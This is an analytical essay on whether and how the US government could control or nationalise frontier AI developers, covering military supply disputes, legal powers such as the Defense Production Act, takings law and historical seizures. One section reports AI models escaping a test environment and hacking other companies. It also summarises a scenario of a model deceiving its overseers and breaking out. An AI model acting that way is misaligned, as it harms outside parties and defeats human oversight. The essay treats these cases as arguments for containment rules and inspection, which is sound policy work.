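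The best closed models may not keep their lead for long, and a lead that others can close within months is a poor reason to buy a company. In the same government assessment, the most capable closed models achieved the most serious kind of exploit on an average of about 20 of 41 recent software flaws. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, achieved it on none. These results contradict the argument in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) that open-weight models have already caught up with the best closed ones, but Woodward and Rogoyski judge that the gap is narrowing.

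To use whatever lead exists, the military needs early access to the best models, enough compute to run them, and protection against theft. It can get access by contract, or compel a company that refuses to supply it. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the Defense Production Act might let the president direct so much compute to a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. This would be close to nationalisation without a change of ownership, though she notes that people disagree about whether it would work in practice.

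Merging the companies would make most sense if America's lead were short but decisive, and if the companies were wasting it by dividing researchers and compute among rival projects. That is an argument for a centralised project, which the government could run through contracts. It would need to own the companies only if they refused to take part and it could not lawfully compel them while they remained private.

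### A supplier that refuses military work

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted terms that allowed any lawful use. Such a refusal is an inconvenience when the military can buy similar models from other companies. But if only one company had an expert-level model, that company could decide what the military was able to do by refusing certain uses.

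Thompson objects that Amodei is neither elected nor accountable to the public, while Congress makes the laws and an elected president commands the armed forces. He quotes Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, who points out that even a narrow exception needs constant interpretation. Someone has to decide what counts as autonomous or defensive, and if the supplier decides, it gains a say over operations. The technology writer John Gruber (2026) also thinks elected leaders should set defence policy, and reads Thompson's essay as a case against corporate rule. He reports that the journalist Nilay Patel read the same passage as a case for fascism.

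Yet the armed forces accept limits from suppliers all the time. In his newsletter Hyperdimensional, the policy writer Dean Ball cites a satellite service that the military is not allowed to use in certain countries and a fighter jet certified only for certain conditions. He accepts that Anthropic's terms look more like policy restrictions than technical ones, and that the military probably should not agree to them. But Smith quotes him as saying that the rational response was to cancel the contract and explain publicly why.

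Government ownership would also resolve only part of Anthropic's objection. Anthropic said current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and offered to work with the Pentagon on the problem. A government owner could overrule the company's refusal, but that would not make the models more reliable. Anthropic also argued that surveillance law was out of date, since the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and browsing without a warrant. Thompson is uneasy about this too, and wants Congress to address it with new laws and stronger oversight.

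The least drastic remedy is to buy from another supplier. OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for classified work on the day the government broke with Anthropic. The Pentagon can also state its terms before signing a contract. According to joohn's *The way we kill now*, a January 2026 memorandum gave the department 180 days to put "all lawful use" language into every AI contract. The government could also run an open-weight model on its own computers, and a supplier can't switch off a model whose weights the government already holds. Grogan is more convincing on this point than on the quality of open models. The government would have to accept a weaker model for as long as closed ones stayed ahead.

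If only one company had a good enough model, the government could order the company to supply it. The government would need to take ownership only if the company defied that order and the government could run the model without the people who objected. A new owner can take over servers and weights, but it can't force researchers to stay or do good work.

### A company that rivals the state

Beyond one refused contract, Thompson worries that AI developers could become too powerful for the United States to control. In January 2026 Amodei said that selling advanced AI chips to China was like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and Thompson asks what would follow if that were literally true. He argues that laws matter only if someone has the power to enforce them. The United States could bomb Iran, he writes, but not North Korea, because North Korea has nuclear weapons. He argues that if AI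 becomes as powerful as those weapons, its developers will gain similar independence, and that the United States cannot tolerate an "independent power structure" that resists its control.

Thompson thinks the government will destroy Anthropic or remove Amodei unless the company leaves the final decisions about its models to Congress and the president. He would prefer Anthropic to survive and acknowledges that today's models do not rival the US military.

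Smith, who is a friend of Amodei's, reaches much the same conclusion from the state's need for a monopoly on force. An American may own a gun, but not a tank with a working main gun or a nuclear bomb. One bomb wouldn't defeat the US military, but it would let the owner destroy a city. Many people in the industry expect AI to become at least that powerful, so Smith thinks they are asking for the equivalent of private nuclear weapons. The chief executive of a company that controlled an obedient superintelligence would effectively rule the world, or be one of several warlords ruling it if other companies had one too. Smith therefore expects any state to try to take control of frontier AI "in some way" once it looks likely to become a weapon of mass destruction.

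*AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, published by the venture capital firm a16z, imagines a wartime company that sells fast food and weapons. The company has just tested an atomic bomb, has two more ready, and offers to supply the military under contract. Few people would want the government to sign the contract and let the company keep the bombs at its headquarters.

But neither Thompson nor Smith shows that the state has to own the developer. Anthropic would keep its shareholders if it accepted Thompson's first outcome, and Smith's "in some way" could mean anything from a licence to confiscation. Their arguments are also partly predictions, and although a government may well crush a company that threatens its power, that doesn't make it right. In a reply to Anthropic's critics, Robert Wiblin argues that people may judge a decision by its probable results as well as by who had the authority to make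 it. Ball, whom Smith quotes at length, thinks that by treating Anthropic as it did, the government told every investor that their property was safe only until the state wanted it for national security.

Timing is also a difficulty, because ownership would make a difference mainly while the government could still take over the company but could no longer tell from outside whether it was obeying the law. Before then, the state is strong enough to reserve certain decisions for the government by law and enforce that law. Once the company is stronger than the state, the state can't nationalise it.

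Until then, a government can require developers to follow its decisions on a few matters, such as military use and the release of dangerous models, and put inspectors inside the companies to check that they comply. This soft nationalisation would give the state a great deal of power, which is itself a danger, but less power than it would have if it also ran the companies.

Competition would help too, since no company can dominate the country if several others have models just as good. Thompson supports open-source models partly because closed ones would leave unimaginable power with their owners. However, the more widely a government allows powerful models to spread, the more people can misuse them.

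### Developers that lose control of their systems

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its most capable models had left a test environment it believed was isolated and entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without permission. In August Meta reported that its AI had also hacked another company. Such incidents weaken the argument that developers can be trusted to manage the risks alone. Because they happened during testing, a government that controlled only the public release of models would have acted too late to prevent them.

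A more capable system could do much more damage. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, imagine a company whose model makes AI research ten times faster. Tests show that the model may soon be able to deceive its overseers and break out of the company's systems, but the company keeps using it because a less careful competitor might otherwise overtake it. Some alarmed employees don't know which official to call. The scenario rests on several disputed assumptions, including that AI progress will outpace methods for controlling it. Wasil and colleagues claim only that it is plausible enough to prepare for.

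Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the OpenAI models did what the company had told them to do and had not "gone rogue", as popularly described. They attribute the incident to human mistakes, as OpenAI had reduced the safeguards and had not isolated the environment properly. They conclude that much of the near-term risk comes from how organisations deploy and contain models. The incident is still worrying on this account, because a company that makes such mistakes with today's models may make them with stronger ones.

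Government officials would not necessarily make fewer mistakes than a private company. A government laboratory would have to isolate its tests just as carefully, and would probably employ many of the same researchers. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a careless centralised project could harm national security more than leaving development in private hands. She wants any such project to have protected ways for staff to dissent, clear conditions for stopping work, and a board with legal authority to block the training of a new model. A government could require most of these safeguards of a private company.

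The government should therefore start with regulation. It could set minimum standards for containment and require immediate reports of failures. Wasil and colleagues recommend regular staff interviews, emergency drills, a hotline staffed by people who understand the danger, and auditors inside companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. To be useful in an emergency, the auditors would also need the power to stop a test. For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse points to CRITIC, an American system for sending critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, it cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

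The case for government ownership would be stronger if competition were causing the failures and no regulator could make the companies slow down. Putting all frontier development under one authority would end the race between American companies. But if the government took over to beat China, the new project would be under the same pressure to hurry.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Several of these arguments are based on an analogy between advanced AI and nuclear weapons. The analogy is partly fair, because either could give its owner enormous power to do harm, and a government needs to know who has that power before it's too late. But not all the reasons for keeping nuclear weapons in state hands apply to AI.

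Nuclear weapons need highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are scarce and difficult to produce. Someone who steals a bomb's design still has to obtain that material and build the bomb, whereas someone who steals a model's weights has the finished model. Governments can count warheads and guard the material, but they can't count copies of a file. The closest equivalent to fissile material is advanced chips, whose supply a government can restrict without owning an AI company. Even with those restrictions, older chips may be enough to run a model that required far better ones to train.

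AI and nuclear weapons differ even more in their civilian uses. Nuclear materials have some, including electricity generation and medicine, but a bomb has almost none. The technology writer M.G. Siegler makes this point against the comparison, noting that even the people most afraid of AI agree that it has good uses. More than a billion people use AI models. Withdrawing a frontier model would take a tool away from programmers, hospitals and schools as well as from possible attackers.

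Edge's *AI Alignment* (2026), a machine-made summary of one reply to the weapon argument, likens AI to industrialisation. Factories made chemical weapons and bombers possible, and governments restricted those weapons without taking over every factory. This is a better comparison for most uses of AI, but a model can be turned to harmful work more easily than a factory can. A car factory can't start making nerve gas at a customer's request, whereas the same model can fix a security flaw for one user and exploit it for another.

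The nuclear comparison would fit best if a developer built a model specifically for attack, with little value to ordinary customers. A government could then reasonably insist on holding that model itself, as it does with finished nuclear weapons. But it could buy or commission the model and leave the rest of the company alone. Where nuclear technology serves civilians, as in power plants, the United States lets private companies operate it under strict security rules.

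### When ownership would be necessary

For each reason, the table gives the lightest remedy likely to be sufficient in the expert-level scenario.

| Reason for a takeover | Lightest sufficient remedy | What would have to be true for ownership to be necessary |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign state may steal the weights | Regulation: enforced security standards, with help from intelligence agencies | The model is safe only if withdrawn from customers, and no company will run it in isolation even for payment |
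| Users may make biological or cyber weapons | Release control, with checks on users and laboratories | Companies keep evading the limits despite penalties, and models beyond the government's reach are far less dangerous |
| A lead may bring a decisive advantage over China | Contracts or compelled supply, with protection against theft | The lead is short but decisive, only a merged effort can use it in time, and the government can't secure one while the companies stay private |
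| A supplier may refuse military uses | Another supplier or an open-weight model; compelled supply if neither is good enough | Only one company has an adequate model, it defies a legal order, and the state can run the model without the staff who object |
| A company may rival the state | Soft nationalisation: government decisions on a short list of matters, with inspectors inside the company | The state can still take over the company but can no longer verify that it obeys |
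| Developers may fail to contain their systems | Regulation: containment standards and resident inspectors who can stop a test | Competition causes the failures, no regulator can slow the companies down, and a state project would be more careful |

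## The legal powers the US government could use

American law gives the president considerable power to make an AI company supply the government and to stop it from exporting its models, but little power to take the company over. Congress granted a general power to requisition property for defence in 1950 but let it lapse in 1953. Congress could grant that power again, or nationalise the companies itself, provided the government paid the owners.

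No court has ruled on the takeover of an AI company. Lawmakers wrote most of the relevant statutes with steel, ships and uranium in mind, so it is often unclear how far they apply to model weights and training runs.

### What the Defense Production Act permits

The DPA began in September 1950, early in the Korean War, with seven titles. According to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress renewed only three in 1953. It dropped the powers to requisition property, control prices and wages, settle labour disputes and restrict credit. The remaining titles let the president direct and finance companies, but not take their property.

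The government can use most of the act's powers only for "national defense". Levin (2025), testifying to a House subcommittee for the Congressional Research Service, said that Congress has repeatedly widened this term. It now covers homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure as well as military production, so it would easily include a model that finds flaws in the software of power stations.

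Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president require a company to accept government contracts and perform them ahead of other work. The Defense Department could place a priority order to use a model on its classified networks, and the developer would have to serve it before its commercial customers. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. The act also protects a company from liability if obeying an order makes it break its promises to other customers.

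Priority orders work well for getting more of what a company already sells, but less well for getting something different. The Commerce Department's regulations let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't meet its regularly established terms of sale, or if the supplier doesn't provide the item ordered. A developer could argue that its ban on certain military uses is one of those terms. The government could reply that "terms of sale" covers only matters such as price and payment. It could also amend the regulations, since the Commerce Department wrote them, not Congress.

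Forcing a company to change its model would be harder still. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay by jhallard, imagines a developer that hands over its latest model without the disputed restrictions, but the model still refuses some military requests because training has built the refusals into its weights. When the government demands a version without them, the company answers that nobody can compel it to supply a product that doesn't exist and that officials can't specify in technical terms. jhallard, who worked on the technical side of a frontier developer and disclaims any legal expertise, expects the government to win eventually because a determined state can change the law. Congress may be able to do so, but that is little help to a president who has only the present act.

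Title I also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to keep scarce masks and gloves in the country. The president could use it to make cloud companies reserve chips for a government AI project. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a further condition, that the president must find that a material is scarce and critical and can't otherwise be obtained without seriously disrupting the civilian market. In the statute, this condition applies to controls on general distribution in that market. An order for the government's own use therefore doesn't require such a finding, but diverting most of the country's advanced chips away from private developers probably would.

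Priority orders do not apply to researchers' labour, because Title I excludes contracts of employment. The president could commandeer a developer's computing time but would still have no way to make its staff work.

Title III lets the president offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies to expand production that defence needs. In October 2026, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million for oil refineries. Purchases and subsidies that exceed $50 million for a single shortfall normally require an act of Congress, although the president can waive many of Title III's limits in an emergency. The sums have grown quickly. Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for the DPA since the 2020 fiscal year, and the Defense Department requested about $30.4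 billion for 2027 alone. But companies can turn the money down, so Title III gives the government influence only over those that want the funding.

Title VII lets the president demand reports and inspect records. President Biden used this power in October 2023, when he ordered developers to report on the training and safety testing of their largest models. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the power did not depend on the order.

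Title VII also allows competitors to make voluntary agreements for national defence, with protection from antitrust suits. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports that in June 2026 Trump delegated this power to the defence secretary to relieve bottlenecks in munitions. Willing AI developers could use such an agreement to share security methods or even pool research, which would make it legally easier to start a centralised project. The attorney general would first have to find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would serve the same purpose.

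### The DPA's expiry date and the 2026 bill

Most of these powers are temporary. Congress has renewed the Defense Production Act (DPA) at least 53 times, but let it lapse in October 2025. In November it revived the act until 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), and the annual defence law then extended it to 30 September. In early September 2026, Trump signed a stopgap law that also covers defence production, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft of these provisions, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), gives the DPA's new expiry date as 11 December 2026.

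If the Defense Production Act lapsed, agencies could not issue new priority contracts, but they could arguably keep placing orders under existing ones, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. A government that wanted to compel an AI company could therefore sign a broad priority contract before a lapse. The Act's protection from liability and its powers over voluntary agreements and foreign investment never expire.

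The DPA Modernization Act, which would renew the DPA until September 2031, passed the House Committee on Financial Services by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026. It would allow priority orders only in response to a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The Congressional Research Service thinks this could restrict the president. But the president declares national emergencies himself, which would weaken the restriction.

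Another change in the text published by the U.S. Congress might matter more. It would limit controls on the general distribution of a material in the civilian market to one year, plus a possible 180 days. A president who diverted the country's chips to a government project would then have about 18 months, which might be enough to train one model, but he would need further legislation to maintain a lasting monopoly.

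By August the bill had no Senate counterpart. A House Rules Committee (2026) filing from June contains a draft amendment to the annual defence bill with the same limit. The defence bill was still unfinished in mid-November, after elections that gave Democrats control of both chambers in the next Congress, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

### Requisition and seizure under statute

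From 1950 to 1953, Title II of the DPA let the president requisition equipment, materials and the facilities needed to make or operate them. He had to find that the need was immediate, that no other source could meet it, and that he had exhausted every other way of getting the property on reasonable terms. He also had to pay just compensation. If the power still existed, a president could plausibly use it to take a data centre, and perhaps the weights stored there. It would be much less suited to taking a whole company, which also consists of contracts, shares and staff.

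Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, a law better known for the military draft, still gives the president a narrower power of seizure. It lets the president order articles or materials that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces, or for the Energy Department. If a producer refuses the order or won't fill it at a reasonable price, the president may take possession of its plant and operate it to produce what the government needs. A separate statute on industrial mobilisation permits similar orders and seizures when war exists or is imminent.

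Section 18 would be hard to apply to AI. A model that millions of civilians use is hardly an article procured exclusively for the armed forces, although a special military version might be. The government would also have to persuade a court that a set of weights is an "article" and that a developer's offices and rented servers are its "plant". Even then, it could take possession only to fill its own orders. Still, the section might allow some seizures without a new act of Congress.

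### Export controls and emergency economic powers

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which has no expiry date, lets the Commerce Department require export licences for goods, software and technology on grounds of national security or foreign policy. The department can impose a requirement on one company by letter, without first publishing a general rule, and the act exempts its decisions from the usual kind of lawsuit against an agency.

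Export controls also apply inside the country, because the law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export. Developers employ many foreign researchers, and an export rule can effectively restrict a model's release at home, as Anthropic's worldwide withdrawal of two models in June 2026 showed. But the government can't use export law to obtain a model, and the regulations generally exclude published technology, so they would do little about open weights after release.

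The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president declare an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad, and then block transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. He could freeze a foreign investor's shares in an AI company or forbid the company to serve customers in China. The act exempts information and informational materials, and a developer might claim that exemption for its model's output.

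The 1977 act allows the president to confiscate property, rather than just block it, only when the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or has been attacked, and only from foreigners who took part in planning or aiding the hostilities or attack. The president could not use this power to confiscate an American company with American shareholders.

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president who declares an emergency must name the statutes he is relying on, and he gets only the powers in those statutes. One of them, in the Communications Act of 1934, lets him take control of facilities for wire communication when there is war or a threat of war, in return for just compensation. A government lawyer might make the aggressive argument that a data centre is such a facility. A court could accept this for the cables and switches, but would have more trouble accepting it for the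 model's weights, because they transmit nothing until someone runs the model.

### Secrecy orders and restricted data

The government might want to stop a model's methods from spreading rather than acquire the model. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 allows this for methods disclosed in patent applications. If a defence agency decides that publication would harm national security, the Patent Office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts for up to a year, and the government can renew it repeatedly. The inventor can claim compensation.

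AI developers can avoid most of this by not applying for patents. They already protect their most valuable methods as trade secrets, and companies would not normally patent a model's weights. Ordinary classification doesn't cover them either, because the executive order that governs it applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls. A developer that signs a classified contract brings its work under those rules.

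The Atomic Energy Act is much broader within its own field. It defines restricted data as all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of nuclear material, and the use of that material to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. The definition applies no matter who produced the information, so a physicist who works out a weapon design at home, with no access to official secrets, has produced restricted data. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

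A model that gave users accurate nuclear weapon designs could fall under the Atomic Energy Act, and the government could ask a court to stop the developer from releasing it. But the act's "restricted data" category covers only nuclear matters, and Congress has created no equivalent for dangerous biology, hacking techniques or AI research.

The courts have never settled whether the born-secret rule is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge blocked publication, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, and no appeals court ruled on the merits. The case also shows that an injunction against one publisher achieves little once another has the same information, and the same would be true of model weights.

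### A seizure without a statute

If no statute authorises a seizure, a president might order one on his own authority. President Truman tried this in April 1952, when steelworkers were about to strike during the Korean War. He ordered Charles Sawyer, the commerce secretary, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills, and the mills' executives stayed on to run them for the government. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorised the seizure.

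Lawyers now rely mostly on the separate opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential actions into three categories:

- **Congress has authorised the action.** The president has his own powers plus everything Congress can delegate, and courts will nearly always uphold him.
- **Congress has been silent.** The president acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the result is likely to depend on events and practical necessity.
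- **Congress is opposed, expressly or by implication.** The president's power is at its "lowest ebb". He wins only if the Constitution gives the matter to him and denies it to Congress.

Jackson concluded that Congress opposed the steel seizure. Congress had passed three statutes on taking private property, and Truman had followed none of them. One was Title II of the DPA, which the government had dismissed as too slow and cumbersome.

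Suppose a president now sends officials to take control of a frontier developer's weights and staff, citing only his duty to protect the country. The company would argue that Congress opposes this, because it let the requisition power lapse in 1953, has renewed the rest of the DPA dozens of times without it, and has left in place a narrower procedure that the president ignored. The president's lawyers would reply that Congress has been silent, because it was only winding down Korean War controls when it let the power lapse and decided nothing about AI.

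The government could cite *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), in which the Supreme Court upheld a president's settlement of American claims against Iran, partly because Congress had long accepted similar settlements. The company would probably still win, because Congress has no comparable history of accepting peacetime seizures of American companies, and Jackson's reasoning about the steel mills applies almost unchanged to an AI developer.

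The president would do better to claim that Congress had authorised him, perhaps by reading Title I's power to allocate "facilities" as a power to occupy them. But in 1950 Congress put requisition in a separate title, which would have been pointless if Title I already included it. In recent years the Supreme Court has also required clear authority from Congress for executive actions of great economic importance, though it is uncertain how strictly the Court would apply that rule to national defence.

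A sudden emergency could change the outcome. Justice Tom Clark, who voted against Truman, thought that a president could act in a grave emergency if Congress had set no procedure for it, and the three dissenters would have allowed more. If a model had escaped its developer's control and were attacking the power grid, few judges would order the government to end its seizure of the company. But fears that China is catching up, or that a company is becoming too powerful, build over months, which gives a president time to ask Congress for authority.

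A court victory might also come too late to help an AI company. The steel companies got their mills back in working order, but officials who held a developer's weights for even a day could copy them, and no judge could be certain they had deleted every copy. To prevent copying, a developer would need an emergency order within hours, and it could get one in time only if it learned of the seizure before the copying began.

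### What the government would owe

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. The government would therefore have to pay for a lawful takeover, but the clause wouldn't prevent one. The government can usually take possession first and let a court decide the amount later. Courts also interpret "public use" broadly, and national defence would qualify.

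Justice Black noted in *Youngstown* that earlier cases cast doubt on whether owners could recover compensation when officials had taken their property without authority. That doubt helped to justify stopping the seizure at once. An AI developer facing an unlawful seizure would have the same reason to seek an injunction rather than wait for compensation.

In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court considered what the government owes when it takes over a working business temporarily. The Army took over a laundry in Omaha during the Second World War and kept it for more than three years. The company had no other plant, so it lost contact with its customers. When the government takes land permanently, it usually doesn't pay for the business on it, because the owner can move that business elsewhere. The Court held that this reasoning doesn't apply to a temporary taking, because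 an owner can't sensibly build a second plant and then abandon it when the first is returned. The government therefore owed some compensation for the customer routes as well as for the building and machines.

A seized AI developer would be in much the same position as the laundry in *Kimball*. Its customers could switch to a rival's model within days and might never return. Under *Kimball*, the government would owe more than rent for the offices and servers if the seizure had also taken away the company's customers.

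The other case, *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), concerned a mine that the government had seized in 1943 to prevent a strike. The managers stayed and little changed, except that they had to fly the American flag and put up signs declaring the mine United States property. The government argued that it had taken nothing of substance. The Court disagreed and ordered it to pay $2,241.26 for the part of the mine's losses caused by a wage increase the government had imposed.

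*Pewee* matters for AI because the easiest way to seize a developer would be to leave its managers in charge under government orders, and that would still be a taking. It is less clear who would bear the losses if the developer was already spending more than it earned. Four justices in *Pewee* thought that a government operating a business must accept the business's losses, as any private operator would. Justice Stanley Reed, whose vote decided the case, would have charged the government only for losses that its own decisions had caused.

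The government would probably still have to pay the company if it only copied the weights. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Takings Clause, and that their value lies in the owner's right to exclude others. If the government kept its copy secret, the developer might lose little, but giving the weights to competitors could destroy most of their value.

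The government usually owes no compensation for lighter controls, which restrict what owners may do with their property. Courts decide these claims by weighing the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. A developer would have a weak claim if it had to delay a release by three months, but a much stronger one if it could never sell its only valuable model, especially if the government then used the model itself.

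### Whether a model is protected speech

The First Amendment might block some controls even if Congress authorised them, but the courts have not decided whether a model or its training counts as speech. The closest precedents concern source code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a dispute over export rules for encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Another appeals court agreed in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) but still upheld an order against distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than the ideas it expressed.

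Weights have a weaker claim to protection as speech than source code, because no programmer writes them and nobody can read them as an explanation of anything. A developer would have a stronger argument if it emphasised its choices in training. It selects the data, decides how the model should answer on contested subjects and trains it to refuse certain requests, which resembles the work of an editor. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about which posts to display as expression. But a developer can't foresee most of its model's output, and in 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

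How much this matters depends on what the government orders. A developer that has to hand over an existing model isn't being forced to say anything new. It would have a stronger argument if the government ordered it to retrain the model to give answers it objects to, because the First Amendment also protects people from having to express a message they reject. A ban on publishing weights would fall in between. The government would defend the ban as a limit on a dangerous tool, and might succeed even if courts treated the weights as speech. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a law against giving foreign terrorist groups training and expert advice, although it accepted that the law restricted speech.

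If the courts gave developers strong speech rights over how their models answer, owning a model could become more attractive to the government. Officials who wanted a model to answer differently might have to buy it, because the government could retrain a model it owned without compelling any company to express anything.

### The railways, the war plants and the atom

The United States has taken control of important industries before, with very different results for the owners.

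| Precedent | Legal basis | Duration | Payment | Return to private hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | A 1916 law allowing the president to take over transport in wartime | December 1917 to March 1920 | A yearly sum based on average operating income over three earlier years | Complete, under a 1920 act |
| Plants seized in the Second World War | At first the president's claimed war powers and a 1940 law on defence orders; from 1943 also a law on labour disputes | Usually weeks or months | Often by agreement that left profits and losses with the owner; otherwise through the courts | Complete; the 1943 law required it within 60 days of restored production |
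| Atomic energy | The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 | From 1947; still in force for weapons | Compensation for patents and privately held nuclear material | Partial: reactors from 1954, nuclear fuel from 1964 |

The railways are the best precedent for a lawful, large-scale seizure. President Wilson took control of them under a statute that Congress had passed before the United States entered the First World War. About three months later, in March 1918, Congress settled the owners' payment and set a time limit for returning the railways. The arrangement protected shareholders well and cost taxpayers more than $1 billion. A similar law for AI could define the emergency in advance, fix a formula for payment and set a date for return. The formula would be harder to write, because past income is a much better guide to the value of a railway than to that of an AI company.

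In June 1941, before the United States had entered the war, President Roosevelt seized a strike-bound aircraft factory in California on an uncertain legal basis. Robert Jackson, then attorney general, defended the seizure. Eleven years later, as a Supreme Court justice in *Youngstown*, he denied that it was a precedent for Truman's seizure of the steel mills, partly because the factory had been working under direct government contracts. An AI developer with large defence contracts would resemble the aircraft factory more closely than one that sold only to the public would.

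Later in the war Roosevelt seized facilities of Montgomery Ward, a retail and mail-order company that had defied his labour officials. A district court ruled that the 1943 law covered only businesses engaged in production, which excluded a retailer. An appeals court reversed the ruling, but the case ended without a final answer because the government had returned the property. A court deciding whether an AI company operates a "plant" under the 1948 law would face much the same problem. The company would also face the same delay as Montgomery Ward, which stayed under government control while the judges disagreed.

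The atomic monopoly comes closest to the centralised project that Aschenbrenner forecast. In a 1946 act, Congress transferred the wartime programme to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, and gave the government ownership of nearly all fissionable material and the plants that made it. Contractors such as General Electric and Union Carbide continued to operate many of the facilities. But the government had paid for the industry from the beginning, so it had few private owners to dispossess, whereas frontier AI developers already have shareholders, lenders and customers around the world. The act is therefore more useful for showing how Congress might organise a state monopoly than how it would acquire one.

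### Which forms of control need Congress

Congress could use its powers over war and interstate commerce to, for example, create a licensing system, revive the requisition power, or transfer every frontier developer to a public corporation. It would have to provide for compensation and respect freedom of speech, and it could not punish a named company without a trial. Courts might still uphold a law that applied to one company if it had a genuine defence purpose. A president acting under such legislation would have Congress's authority as well as his own, so most of the argument over *Youngstown* would no longer apply.

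Without a new act, the position is roughly as follows.

| Form of control | What existing law allows | Where the government would need Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Demands for information under the DPA; security rules in government contracts | Binding standards for all frontier developers |
| Release control | Export licences, including for access by foreign nationals | A general power to stop releases within the United States |
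| Compelled supply | Priority orders for models a company already offers | Probably, to force a company to retrain a model |
| Equity stake | Purchase from a willing seller, if an existing fund permits it | New money, or the forced transfer of shares |
| Seizure | Possession after refusal of certain military orders, or in war | Almost any other seizure |
| Nationalisation | Nothing that forces owners to sell | The power to take the company, and the money to pay for it |
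| Centralised project | Contracts, DPA finance and voluntary agreements with willing companies | Large new funding, or any forced merger |

A president could combine priority orders, export licences and contract terms to gain substantial control over AI developers, a form of soft nationalisation that would need Congress only for the next renewal of the DPA. He could also threaten to use these powers together, and a company might give in before a court decided whether he was entitled to any of them. But he would need a majority in both chambers of Congress to take ownership of a developer that refused to sell its shares.

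## What the state would have to take, and what it would cost

Even if a law allowed the government to nationalise an AI company, it would have to decide what to take. A frontier developer depends on people, files, contracts and money, and owns only some of them.

| What the developer needs | Who owns it | Whether a US order can take it | How fast it loses value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer | Yes | Within months, as newer models appear |
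| Training code and methods | The developer, though much of the know-how is only in researchers' heads | The files only | Within months, unless the same people keep improving them |
| Staff | Nobody | No | As soon as people leave |
| Compute | Mostly cloud companies and other lessors; Alphabet owns much of its own | Yes, inside the United States | Over several years |
| Power contracts | Mostly the owners of the data centres | Yes, inside the United States | Slowly, since grid connections are scarce |
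| Customers | Nobody; the developer has contracts with them | The contracts only | Within days or weeks, if they can switch |
| Cash for the next model | The developer | Yes, but the state would have to pay a dollar for each dollar | Only as the developer spends it |

### Files and rented machines

The weights are the easiest part to take, but they go out of date quickly. jhallard expects a model in government hands to fall behind the best closed models within three months, and perhaps behind what hobbyists can run at home within a year. In a Guardian article summarised by InternetUA's *Якщо “бульбашка” ШІ лусне* (2026), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders note that developers spend enormous sums on models that successors may replace within months. Going out of date matters less in the expert-level scenario, because a model that can do a biologist's work today can still do it next year, even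 though it will have lost its lead over rivals.

The state would also need the company's methods to train the next model. As jhallard points out, another developer can use new chips immediately but may struggle to adopt an improvement designed for a different model architecture. Much of the most valuable knowledge is unwritten, so officials who took only the files could run the current model but not improve it much.

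They would also need a lot of compute. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) estimates that at least $5.9 billion of this went on training, research and internal use.

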